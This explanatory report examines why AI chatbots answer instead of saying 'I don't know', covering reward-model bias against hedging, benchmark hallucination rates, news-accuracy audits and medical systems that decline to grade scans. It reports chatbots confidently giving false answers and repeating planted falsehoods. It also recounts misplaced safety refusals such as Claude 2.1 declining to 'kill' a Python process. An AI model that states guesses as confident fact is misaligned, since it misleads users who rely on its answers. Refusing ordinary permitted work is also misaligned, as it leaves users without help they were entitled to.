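The first-person hedge made people more accurate but less keen to use the product. It did not significantly change how capable or honest they thought the system was. The impersonal hedge did not make people less keen to use the product, but its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. A company choosing between the two based on customer surveys would pick the impersonal hedge, even though there is less evidence that it helps users.

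A strong hedge can also reduce a product's use nearly as much as declining to answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 88% of answers introduced with "I'm sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If a model strongly hedges a correct answer, users lose most of the benefit.

People who need an answer for their work may be more tolerant of a system that says "I don't know". Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied an assistant that answers policy questions from World Bank reports and cites the page. If the reports do not support an answer, the assistant says it doesn't know, explains why and suggests another way to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in the trial, most from outside the World Bank.

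Most of the 20 users interviewed welcomed the abstentions. One said "I don't know" was "half of the answer", and several took it as a sign of a gap in the research. Two saw it as a weakness of the product, and one of them said of repeated non-answers, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Another found the phrase rude and would have preferred a suggestion such as "do you mean?"

In the final survey, 89% of 118 users said they would recommend AVA. Only 24% of its users had also used another AI service in the past week, compared with 80% of people still waiting for access, so an abstaining product may win users from its rivals. These figures probably overstate AVA's appeal, because only 243 of the 2,212 people offered access completed the survey, and 73% of all users never came back for a second session. Many users may also have seen few abstentions, since AVA declined 40–70% of queries when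 its library held about 50 reports, but fewer than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000. Its developers reduced non-answers by expanding the library, which doesn't require lowering the threshold for answering.

### How a dislike of doubt enters training

Users' preferences also affect how a model behaves before anyone buys it. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of replies, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down replies that decline or admit doubt, so this process trains a chatbot to sound sure of itself. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues preferred false answers to none, so a reward model trained on their preferences would have scored false answers above replies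 that declined.

Reward models show a bias against hedged answers. A hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the right answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Adjusting the reward models greatly reduced the bias.

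Another option is to tell the rater how much an abstention is worth. A scoring guide in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a confident wrong answer 1 out of 5 and "I don't know" 3. If a confident right answer gets 5, an abstention scores halfway between right and wrong, so answering earns a higher expected score only when the probability of being right is above 0.5. This is much better than rewarding every guess, but the threshold is still too low for the user in the example, who wants answers only above 0.9.

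### How many errors come back to the company

None of these studies measures $q$, the chance that a user notices an error and blames the product, but several suggest that people miss many errors. One reason is that wrong answers usually look like right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

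The tests also included questions that left out who or what they were about. The models attempted 471 of these, and stated their assumption or mentioned the gap in only 27. The other 444 answers read as if the question had been complete, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that the answer was about something other than what they meant.

A wrong answer can also make people less critical, and so confident in it that they are unlikely to complain. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, designed questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong. People with access to the advice almost never suspended judgement. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made them more careful, but they still suspended judgement far less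 often than people without the advice.

Students may be easily satisfied by a detailed answer. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, an Education Week opinion piece by Wineburg and Ziv (2025), describes a pilot study in which students assessed a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. "It gave a detailed response," one wrote. The article quotes only two students and gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how common this reaction is.

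Hedging could raise or lower $q$. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people searched the internet on 34% of the questions where the AI said it was unsure and 23% of those where it did not. Users who check more catch more errors, but they may blame the product less if it warned them.

Hedges also have to appear on the answers that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this on a task that people did with an AI system. When the researchers hedged only the wrong replies, people's acceptance of those replies fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct replies did not change significantly. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct replies, and the effect on acceptance was not statistically significant. A company could therefore annoy its users with hedges while doing little to protect them.

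### Rivals and running costs

A user who gets no answer can ask another chatbot. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, predicted in a 2025 essay for The Conversation that this would ruin a product that often abstained. Live Science carried the essay as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing agrees with OpenAI's researchers that a confidence threshold would reduce hallucination, but argues that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users accustomed to confident answers "would likely abandon such systems rapidly".

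The evidence for this is mixed. The AVA user who threatened to go to Google and the low ratings for single abstentions both fit the prediction. However, in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, abstaining on 22% of questions did not significantly lower overall ratings. The 30% figure may also be too high for everyday use. GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions, but those are obscure by design, and many ordinary requests, such as rewording an email, involve no fact that the model could be unsure of. Errors also drive users away. One AVA user started using it after finding a false output from ChatGPT.

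In the illustrative model, competition increases the company's loss from a non-answer, say from 0.3 to 1. A company with $q = 0.1$ should then answer everything, while one with $q = 1$ should still abstain below a threshold of 0.8. Competition therefore does the most harm where users rarely discover errors.

If users discover false answers, competition could favour the more careful company. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models sellers of AI services who compete for repeat customers, some of whom lose more than others from a hallucinated answer. Each seller chooses which language model to use and what to charge. Competition pushes the price down to the lowest level at which sellers still have a reason to make an effort. That price must leave some profit on future sales, because otherwise a careless seller would have nothing to lose. Customers who never learn that an answer was false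 would not leave because of it, so this pressure is weak when $q$ is low.

Xing also objects that estimating confidence takes more computation, which adds up over millions of queries a day. This is true of methods that compare several answers to the same question, but using word probabilities adds almost no computation, and a model trained to decline needs no second attempt. Chatbots already use far more computation than conventional search engines, so companies evidently accept higher running costs when they expect customers to value the result.

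How much a company would pay for a confidence check also depends on $q$. At $q = 0.1$, all ten cases in the example are above the company's threshold, so the check would be worth nothing because the company would answer every case anyway. At $q = 1$, the check would let the company decline the six least certain cases, raising its expected total from −10.4 to 0.3. It should then be willing to pay up to about 1.07 per question, slightly more than the value of a right answer.

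### Inside product teams

The evidence from people who build these products is mostly testimony. *Abstention as a Routing Decision*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes how a team can drift away from abstention without deciding to. When the model abstains, a customer complains the same day that the AI is broken, and someone has to explain why. A wrong answer may sit in a contract or an email draft for weeks, and the harm may never be traced to the model. Each time the team revises the model's instructions, it responds to the complaints it can see.

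Another cause, according to the post, is how companies divide up the work. The person who writes the model's instructions is usually responsible for both how well it performs and when it abstains. If that person's targets cover only performance, they will put it ahead of abstention. A second post, tianpan.co's *Calibrated Abstention*, adds that users click "thumbs down" far more often on visible refusals than on false answers, which they would have to check to recognize.

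This is one blog's account, and neither post reports data from a named company. Still, the mechanism is plausible and is consistent with the experiments on users. It also means that a company's effective $q$ can be lower than the true one. If an error drives a customer away six months later and nobody connects the two, the team will set its threshold as if the error had done no harm.

### Why experts guess to protect their reputations

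Human experts are under similar pressure. In a job interview at the consultancy McKinsey, interviewers told Daryl Morey, a basketball executive, that he was not certain enough in his opinions. When he replied that this was because he wasn't certain, they said that clients were paying half a million dollars a year, so he had to be sure. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018; published in the American Political Science Review in 2020) opens with this story and develops a theory of why even competent experts will not admit ignorance.

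In the model, an expert is either competent or incompetent, and a question is either answerable or unanswerable. A competent expert learns the answers to all answerable questions, and only answerable questions, while an incompetent expert never learns any answers. In the simplest version, experts care only about how likely the client thinks they are to be competent.

For example, suppose half of all experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. If everyone is honest, the experts who say "I don't know" are the incompetent ones (50% of all experts) and the competent ones with an unanswerable question (0.5 × 0.6 = 30%). Hearing "I don't know" therefore lowers the client's estimate that the expert is competent from 50% to 30/80, or about 38%.

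Now suppose the client later learns the right answer. An expert who doesn't know it can guess, and half the time the guess will be right and the client will conclude that the expert is competent. If the guess is wrong, the client learns only that the expert did not know, so the estimate is 0.38, the same as after an honest admission. On average, guessing gives

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.38 \approx 0.69.$$

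Guessing can improve an expert's reputation and can't leave it worse than admitting "I don't know" would, so even competent experts guess when they don't know the answer. Checking their answers does not prevent this.

The argument depends on the client not treating a wrong guess as proof of incompetence. Backus and Little justify this by noting that a competent expert facing an unanswerable question has the same incentive to guess as an incompetent one, so the client can't tell from a wrong guess which of them made it. If clients could threaten to assume incompetence anyway, honesty would sometimes be possible, but Backus and Little don't consider such a threat credible.

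The result changes if the client also learns whether the question was answerable. A competent expert would have known that it was not, so anyone who answered it must be incompetent. An expert who said "I don't know" to it keeps the original reputation of 0.5, since nobody could have done better. But saying "I don't know" to an answerable question now reveals incompetence. These are the expected reputations in the example:

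| Expert | Says "I don't know" | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, with an unanswerable question | 0.50 | 0 |
| Incompetent | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Competent and incompetent experts now both do better by admitting ignorance. If more than half the questions were answerable, incompetent experts would sometimes guess, but competent ones would still admit it when they didn't know.

A client who can check only one thing gains more from checking whether the question was answerable than from checking the answer. In an example where experts also care very slightly about whether the client makes a good decision, nobody ever admits ignorance if the client checks only the answer. If the client instead checks only whether the question was answerable, competent experts always admit ignorance and incompetent ones do so 80% of the time. Backus and Little conclude that companies may do better to have experts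 managed by other experts, who can recognise an impossible question.

The theory helps explain why a chatbot company would worry about looking less capable than its rivals. It also suggests that an abstention does less damage when users can see that no system could have answered. AVA's abstentions come close to this case, because a user can understand that the World Bank's reports do not cover a subject. But when a general chatbot says it doesn't know who designed a bridge, the answer probably exists somewhere, and a rival may give it. The theory also covers only a single question, whereas a large customer can test a chatbot on thousands and measure how often it is wrong.

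### Customers who ask for honesty

Some users do want to know when a system is unsure. The mathematician Terence Tao told The Atlantic in February 2026 that AI tools give no good indication of how confident they are, which makes them less useful. "We would appreciate more honest AIs," he said in the interview, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quoted. Mathematicians check a proof before they rely on it, so they are likely to find the errors (their $q$ in the illustrative model is close to 1), and a confident false claim wastes their time.

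Tao was asking for stated confidence, though, and said it was fine to propose something tentatively as long as the doubt was flagged. A company could satisfy this kind of customer with a system that never abstains, provided that the confidence it showed was accurate. Wineburg and Ziv want chatbots to admit ignorance so that students learn to do the same. Teachers and school authorities often choose the software that students use, so a product that students find less satisfying could still sell.

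According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's stated policy, the Model Spec, also ranks abstaining above giving a wrong answer. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the document a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. The Model Spec therefore describes what the company is aiming for, and its models may fall short.

A company could follow this ranking perfectly and still guess far too often for its users. At $q = 0.1$, the company in the example loses 0.3 from a non-answer and an average of 0.9 from a wrong answer, which fits the ranking, but its threshold for answering is only 0.32. Its interests would conflict with the ranking only if $q$ were below 1/30, where it would lose less from a wrong answer than from a non-answer.

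## How often do chatbots on sale decline to answer?

In August 2024, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on prompts about the news, and they declined to answer 31% of them. In August 2025 they declined none, and the share of prompts on which they repeated a false claim had risen from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase to a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots that could now search the web stopped declining and began to repeat falsehoods from unreliable sites.

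### Audits of news answers

The share of replies that neither declined nor repeated the false claim also rose, from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. In every hundred replies, 31 fewer non-answers went with 14 more sound replies and 17 more false ones. Users were worse off overall if a repeated falsehood does more than 14/17, or about 0.8, times as much harm as a sound reply does good. The selective risk rose from 26% (18 of 69 answers) to 35%.

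Web search arrived in the same year that the chatbots stopped declining, and it could have changed any of their replies. A chatbot without search can provide little information about events more recent than its training data, while one with search may find a careful report or propaganda. If the chatbots had changed only by no longer declining, these figures would mean that they got 17 of the 31 extra prompts wrong, and so had been right to decline many of them. To separate the effect of search from the effect of no longer declining, someone would have to run the same chatbots with search switched off.

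The effect also varied between companies. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, a news report on the audit, the share of false replies from Google's Gemini rose from 7% to 17%, while the share from Anthropic's Claude did not change. Inflection's chatbot had the highest share in 2025, at 57%.

NewsGuard built every prompt around a claim it knew to be false. Some prompts asked about the claim neutrally, some assumed it was true, and some tried to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. The 35% is therefore not an error rate for everyday questions. On prompts like these, a correction is also better than an abstention, because it tells the user that the claim is false.

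The 31% also includes refusals based on topic. Axios reports that in 2024 most chatbots had been trained to decline most questions about news and politics, as well as questions they could not answer. A chatbot that declines every question about an election is following a rule about topics, which is closer to safety refusal than to abstention. Part of the fall to zero may therefore come from companies relaxing such rules, rather than from a change in how the chatbots handled uncertainty.

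In a larger study that used real audience questions, the assistants almost never declined to answer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. They put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round.

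Journalists then assessed 2,709 of the answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45%, most often with sources, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. There were more than 30 answers with a significant accuracy problem for each refusal. One of the questions answered worst was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. 47% of the answers to it had a significant problem other than sourcing. The death toll was still changing, so a careful assistant could have said that no final figure existed.

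When the BBC compared its own results from the two rounds, refusals had become rarer and the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%, so the study does not support the idea that declining less means more errors. The assistants may have improved enough to answer questions they would once have got wrong. Still, far too many answers had problems for a refusal rate of 0.5% to indicate that the assistants knew the answers to nearly all the questions.

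By 2026, chatbots with web search were doing better on planted falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots, which corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. The first page of results from a search engine left the false story unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

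This result is not directly comparable with the 35% from 2025, because NPR's test covered fewer chatbots, used no prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and counted a muddled answer as a failure. But it shows that a chatbot can stop declining to answer without spreading propaganda, if it can find good evidence and weigh it. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, so abstention would still be useful in those cases.

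Some chatbots express doubt where few people would see it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this caveat as a correction.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found a similar lack of caution in a smaller set of questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on five criteria, one of which includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. However, chatbots sometimes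 presented outdated rules or figures as current, and several gave a single answer to questions whose answer differs between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For such questions, a chatbot could ask where the user lives rather than declining outright.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

News audits mix several reasons for declining and often don't count abstentions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures abstention more directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Models answer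 without web search or other tools.

Another language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Let $A$ be the share of all questions with a correct reply and $W$ the share with a wrong one. The benchmark has three main measures: accuracy, which is $A$, and

$$\text{net score} = 100\,(A - W), \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{1 - A}.$$

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are false.

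Suppose two models each get 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 300 |
| Wrong | 120 | 70 |
| Declined | 80 | 630 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 120/200 = 60% | 70/700 = 10% |
| Selective risk | 120/920 = 13% | 70/370 = 19% |
| Net score | 68 | 23 |

Model A's hallucination rate is six times as high as Model B's, but Model A's answers are more likely to be true. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one, and Model A rarely lacks the right answer.

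The best policy for the net score can also produce a high hallucination rate. At a penalty of 1, the system with ten cases from the discussion of Chow's rule should answer all of them to maximize its net score, but its hallucination rate would then be 100%. Abstaining too often lowers the rate, because questions the model could have answered correctly are added to the denominator, which counts every question it did not answer correctly. A low rate is therefore a good sign only if accuracy has not fallen.

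In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, as having the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%. It got that rate by rarely giving a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. But a model of that size knows few of the answers, so few people would buy it as a source of facts.

Safety refusals can also distort the count. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had filters that flagged some requests as risky. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that a flagged request sent through Anthropic's interface for developers produced a refusal. The tester could count this as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) used Opus 4.8, which answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. Those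 refusals could otherwise have looked like admissions of ignorance, but the resulting score partly measures another model.

### Results for the models of 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when its benchmark was released in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. It also reports that the models with the highest accuracy, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among those most inclined to guess. Their hallucination rates were more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was below 30%.

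Hallucination rates still varied very widely among the models of mid-2026. At one point that year, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate, 17%, and GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, 57%. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post that quotes the company's chart, gives 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the figure for GPT-5.5 is right, the most accurate model of the time answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly. These models were comparable in general ability, so the differences probably come largely from how their developers trained them to handle doubt.

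The table shows the latest figures, all from version 1.1. In its summaries, Artificial Analysis gives exact accuracy only for the leading models, so the other accuracy figures are upper limits inferred from the published rankings. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% |
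| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | below 79% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | below 79% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | at most 66% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most 66% | 4% |

Fable's rate can be calculated from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67, the highest of any model, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The difference means that it was wrong on about 12% of the questions and declined or partly answered the other 9%. It was therefore wrong on about 57% of the 21% it didn't get fully right, though rounding in the published figures means that the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

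Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the hallucination rates for OpenAI's models and ranks Astra second to Fable in accuracy. The limit for the Gemini models comes from their net scores, which cannot be above the third-place score of 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy above 66% would have a net score above 64.

On this evidence, the leading models of late 2026 differ more in caution than in knowledge. When Fable and Astra do not have the right answer, they give a wrong one more than half the time, while the two Gemini models almost never do. For every hundred questions, Fable gives at least 13 more right answers than Carbon, but it also gives 12 wrong ones, compared with at most 4 for Carbon.

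Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on the error penalty. At the benchmark's own penalty of 1, Fable scores higher. At a penalty of 9, Fable would score about −29 points per hundred questions, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat it. Carbon would score about 54 if its accuracy were 66%, and would still beat Fable if its accuracy were only 20%.

These figures don't measure how often chatbots decline everyday questions. The benchmark's questions are difficult by design, and a chatbot with web search can look up many of the answers. The results are more relevant when the chatbot doesn't search or finds nothing useful.

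### Releases that promised fewer false answers

Companies have advertised greater caution in their models since at least 2023. That November, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude 2.1, made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 in a test of difficult factual questions. The test scored admissions of uncertainty separately from wrong answers, and Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely than Claude 2.0 to decline when it would otherwise have been wrong.

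Much of the public reaction concerned a different behaviour, the misplaced safety refusal, in which a model treats a routine request as harmful. In one widely shared example, Claude 2.1 refused to help a user "kill" a Python process, the ordinary term for stopping a program. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised fewer unnecessary refusals. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether customers dislike a model that admits ignorance, though users who met both kinds of refusal may not have told them apart.

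OpenAI made similar claims for GPT-5 in August 2025. It said that with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When OpenAI removed the images from questions that depended on them, its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Again, the loudest complaints were about something else, in this case the withdrawal of GPT-4o, whose manner users found warmer. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

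GPT-5 was much less cautious about facts it had to recall. Its results on the SimpleQA questions that Kalai and colleagues used work out to a hallucination rate of 86% by AA-Omniscience's definition, compared with about 25% for GPT-5-mini. The prompt itself shows that an image is missing, just as it shows that a number is missing from a maths problem, so success on that test does not necessarily carry over to facts the model never learned.

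The clearest example from 2026 is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. The announcement gave it a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then returned to the original values by the following day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance.

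Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told *Fortune* that the technical document for Astra contained "barely any details about the evaluation". The document did not even give the number of test questions. Without such details, an outsider cannot tell whether the rate fell because Astra knew more or because it abstained more.

An independent test suggests that both happened. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol declined or partly answered 8% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly, while Astra did so with 49%. The hallucination rate, which is the share of those questions answered wrongly, therefore fell from 92% to 51%. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, which makes it unlikely that Astra had simply begun to decline questions it could answer.

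The 4.2% and the 51% describe the same model, so the rate depends heavily on how it is defined. A company can choose its own questions and denominator, so customers cannot compare two announcements that give only a "hallucination rate". The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra also does not prove that OpenAI's next version was less cautious, because Artificial Analysis had switched to the harder set of questions in between.

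Google's models moved further in the same direction. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest accuracy of any model at the time. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower, and by the autumn of 2026 Gemini 4 Argon's was 4% on the newer questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking partly to lower hallucination. Despite this caution, Google also reached the top of the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon led both the overall ranking and AA-Omniscience at its launch in October.

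At launch, however, Google offered Argon and Carbon only to selected users, so their first results came from tests rather than widespread public use. Not all other companies have followed Google. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 earlier in the year, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when it was uncertain.

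## What has happened when medical AI was allowed to abstain?

From late 2018, years before Google released Gemini 4, nurses in Thailand used one of its programs to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. The program declined to grade photographs that fell below a set standard of quality. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the effects at 11 clinics, based on observations of the nurses at work and interviews with them.

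### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results took up to ten weeks. Google's program had been more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

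*Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) reports that the program declined to grade 21% of the images taken in the clinics, although human readers found them acceptable. The program's developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The rate probably varied widely between clinics, since *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, puts it at 8% to 39%.

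This rejector checked the quality of the photograph, not the program's confidence in a diagnosis. The check makes sense because blur can hide early signs of disease, but a photograph that fails it can still show enough for a diagnosis.

At first, every patient with an ungradable image had to see an eye specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no disease in the picture, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections made the delays worse. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

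By Chow's rule, the threshold suited rejections that burdened patients much less than these did. Google responded by reducing the burden, which required no change to the program or its threshold. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review the ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed an appointment had to travel.

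The original rule had a medical reason. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, a 2019 study of human graders, notes that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease, which is why screening programmes usually refer them. The graders disagreed about which images were ungradable, and their rates ranged from 3% to 27%. A rejection rate of 21% is therefore within the human range, though at the high end.

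In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the program on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

HealthExec, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that field images at a hospital in India were also often too poor for the tool to give a diagnosis. The project in Thailand continued despite its early trouble. In February 2025, Google and its licensing partner Perceptra announced a plan to screen about a million people there over ten years, according to Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025).

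### Decision referral in breast screening

Breast screening is a more natural place for a system that abstains, because radiologists already read every scan and most scans show no sign of cancer. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a method they call decision referral. The system gives each set of mammograms (X-rays of the breasts) a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks, and two thresholds divide the scores into three groups:

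1. Below the lower threshold, the system classifies the scan as normal.
2. Above the upper threshold, it classifies the scan as suspicious.
3. Between the two, it gives no classification and a radiologist reads the scan unaided.

Leibig and colleagues simulated this with past scans from the German screening programme. These are their results for two screening sites whose scans the system had not trained on. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

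| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0% |
| AI on every scan | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, cautious thresholds | 89.6% | 94.0% | 44.5% |
| Decision referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, looser lower threshold | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The AI did worse than a radiologist when it had to classify every scan. But it was more accurate than the radiologists on the scans where it was confident, so letting it classify only those and leaving the rest to a radiologist gave better results than either alone. The main version of this combination gave about ten fewer false alarms per thousand healthy women than a single radiologist did.

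The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, including the wrong ones. It also included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so it could not show whether the system would catch cancers both radiologists had missed. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study.

### What PRAIM withheld and what radiologists saw

Vara's system then went into ordinary use. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either found something suspicious, a group of radiologists decided together whether to recall her for more tests.

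The AI scored every scan, but only radiologists who chose its viewing software saw any result:

| The AI's assessment | Share of scans | What a radiologist saw in the AI viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 56.7% | A "normal" tag in the list of scans, before reading |
| Not confident | about 42% | No tag and no alert |
| Confidently suspicious | 1.5% | No tag; an alert marking the suspicious area, but only after the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious |

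The system therefore withheld its assessment of about two scans in five. It also delayed its suspicious findings, to keep radiologists from simply following the AI. A radiologist reading an untagged scan therefore didn't know whether the AI was uncertain about it or found it highly suspicious. Unlike in the simulation, people still read all the normal scans, so the AI never made the final decision.

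Eisemann and colleagues compared women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer with women for whom neither did:

| Adjusted result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Detection increased by 17.6%, with a margin of error from 5.7% to 30.8%. The difference in recalls could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never would. Finding it can save a life or lead to unnecessary treatment, and follow-up over two to three years should help show how the benefits compare with the harms.

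The alerts probably account for much of the gain. They appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment on 1,077 of these, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per thousand women in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 scans where radiologists dismissed the alert.

The comparison was not randomised. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that gives more weight to scans about equally likely to end up in either group. Before this adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per thousand women and the other group had 38.4, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment. Several alternative analyses gave similar results.

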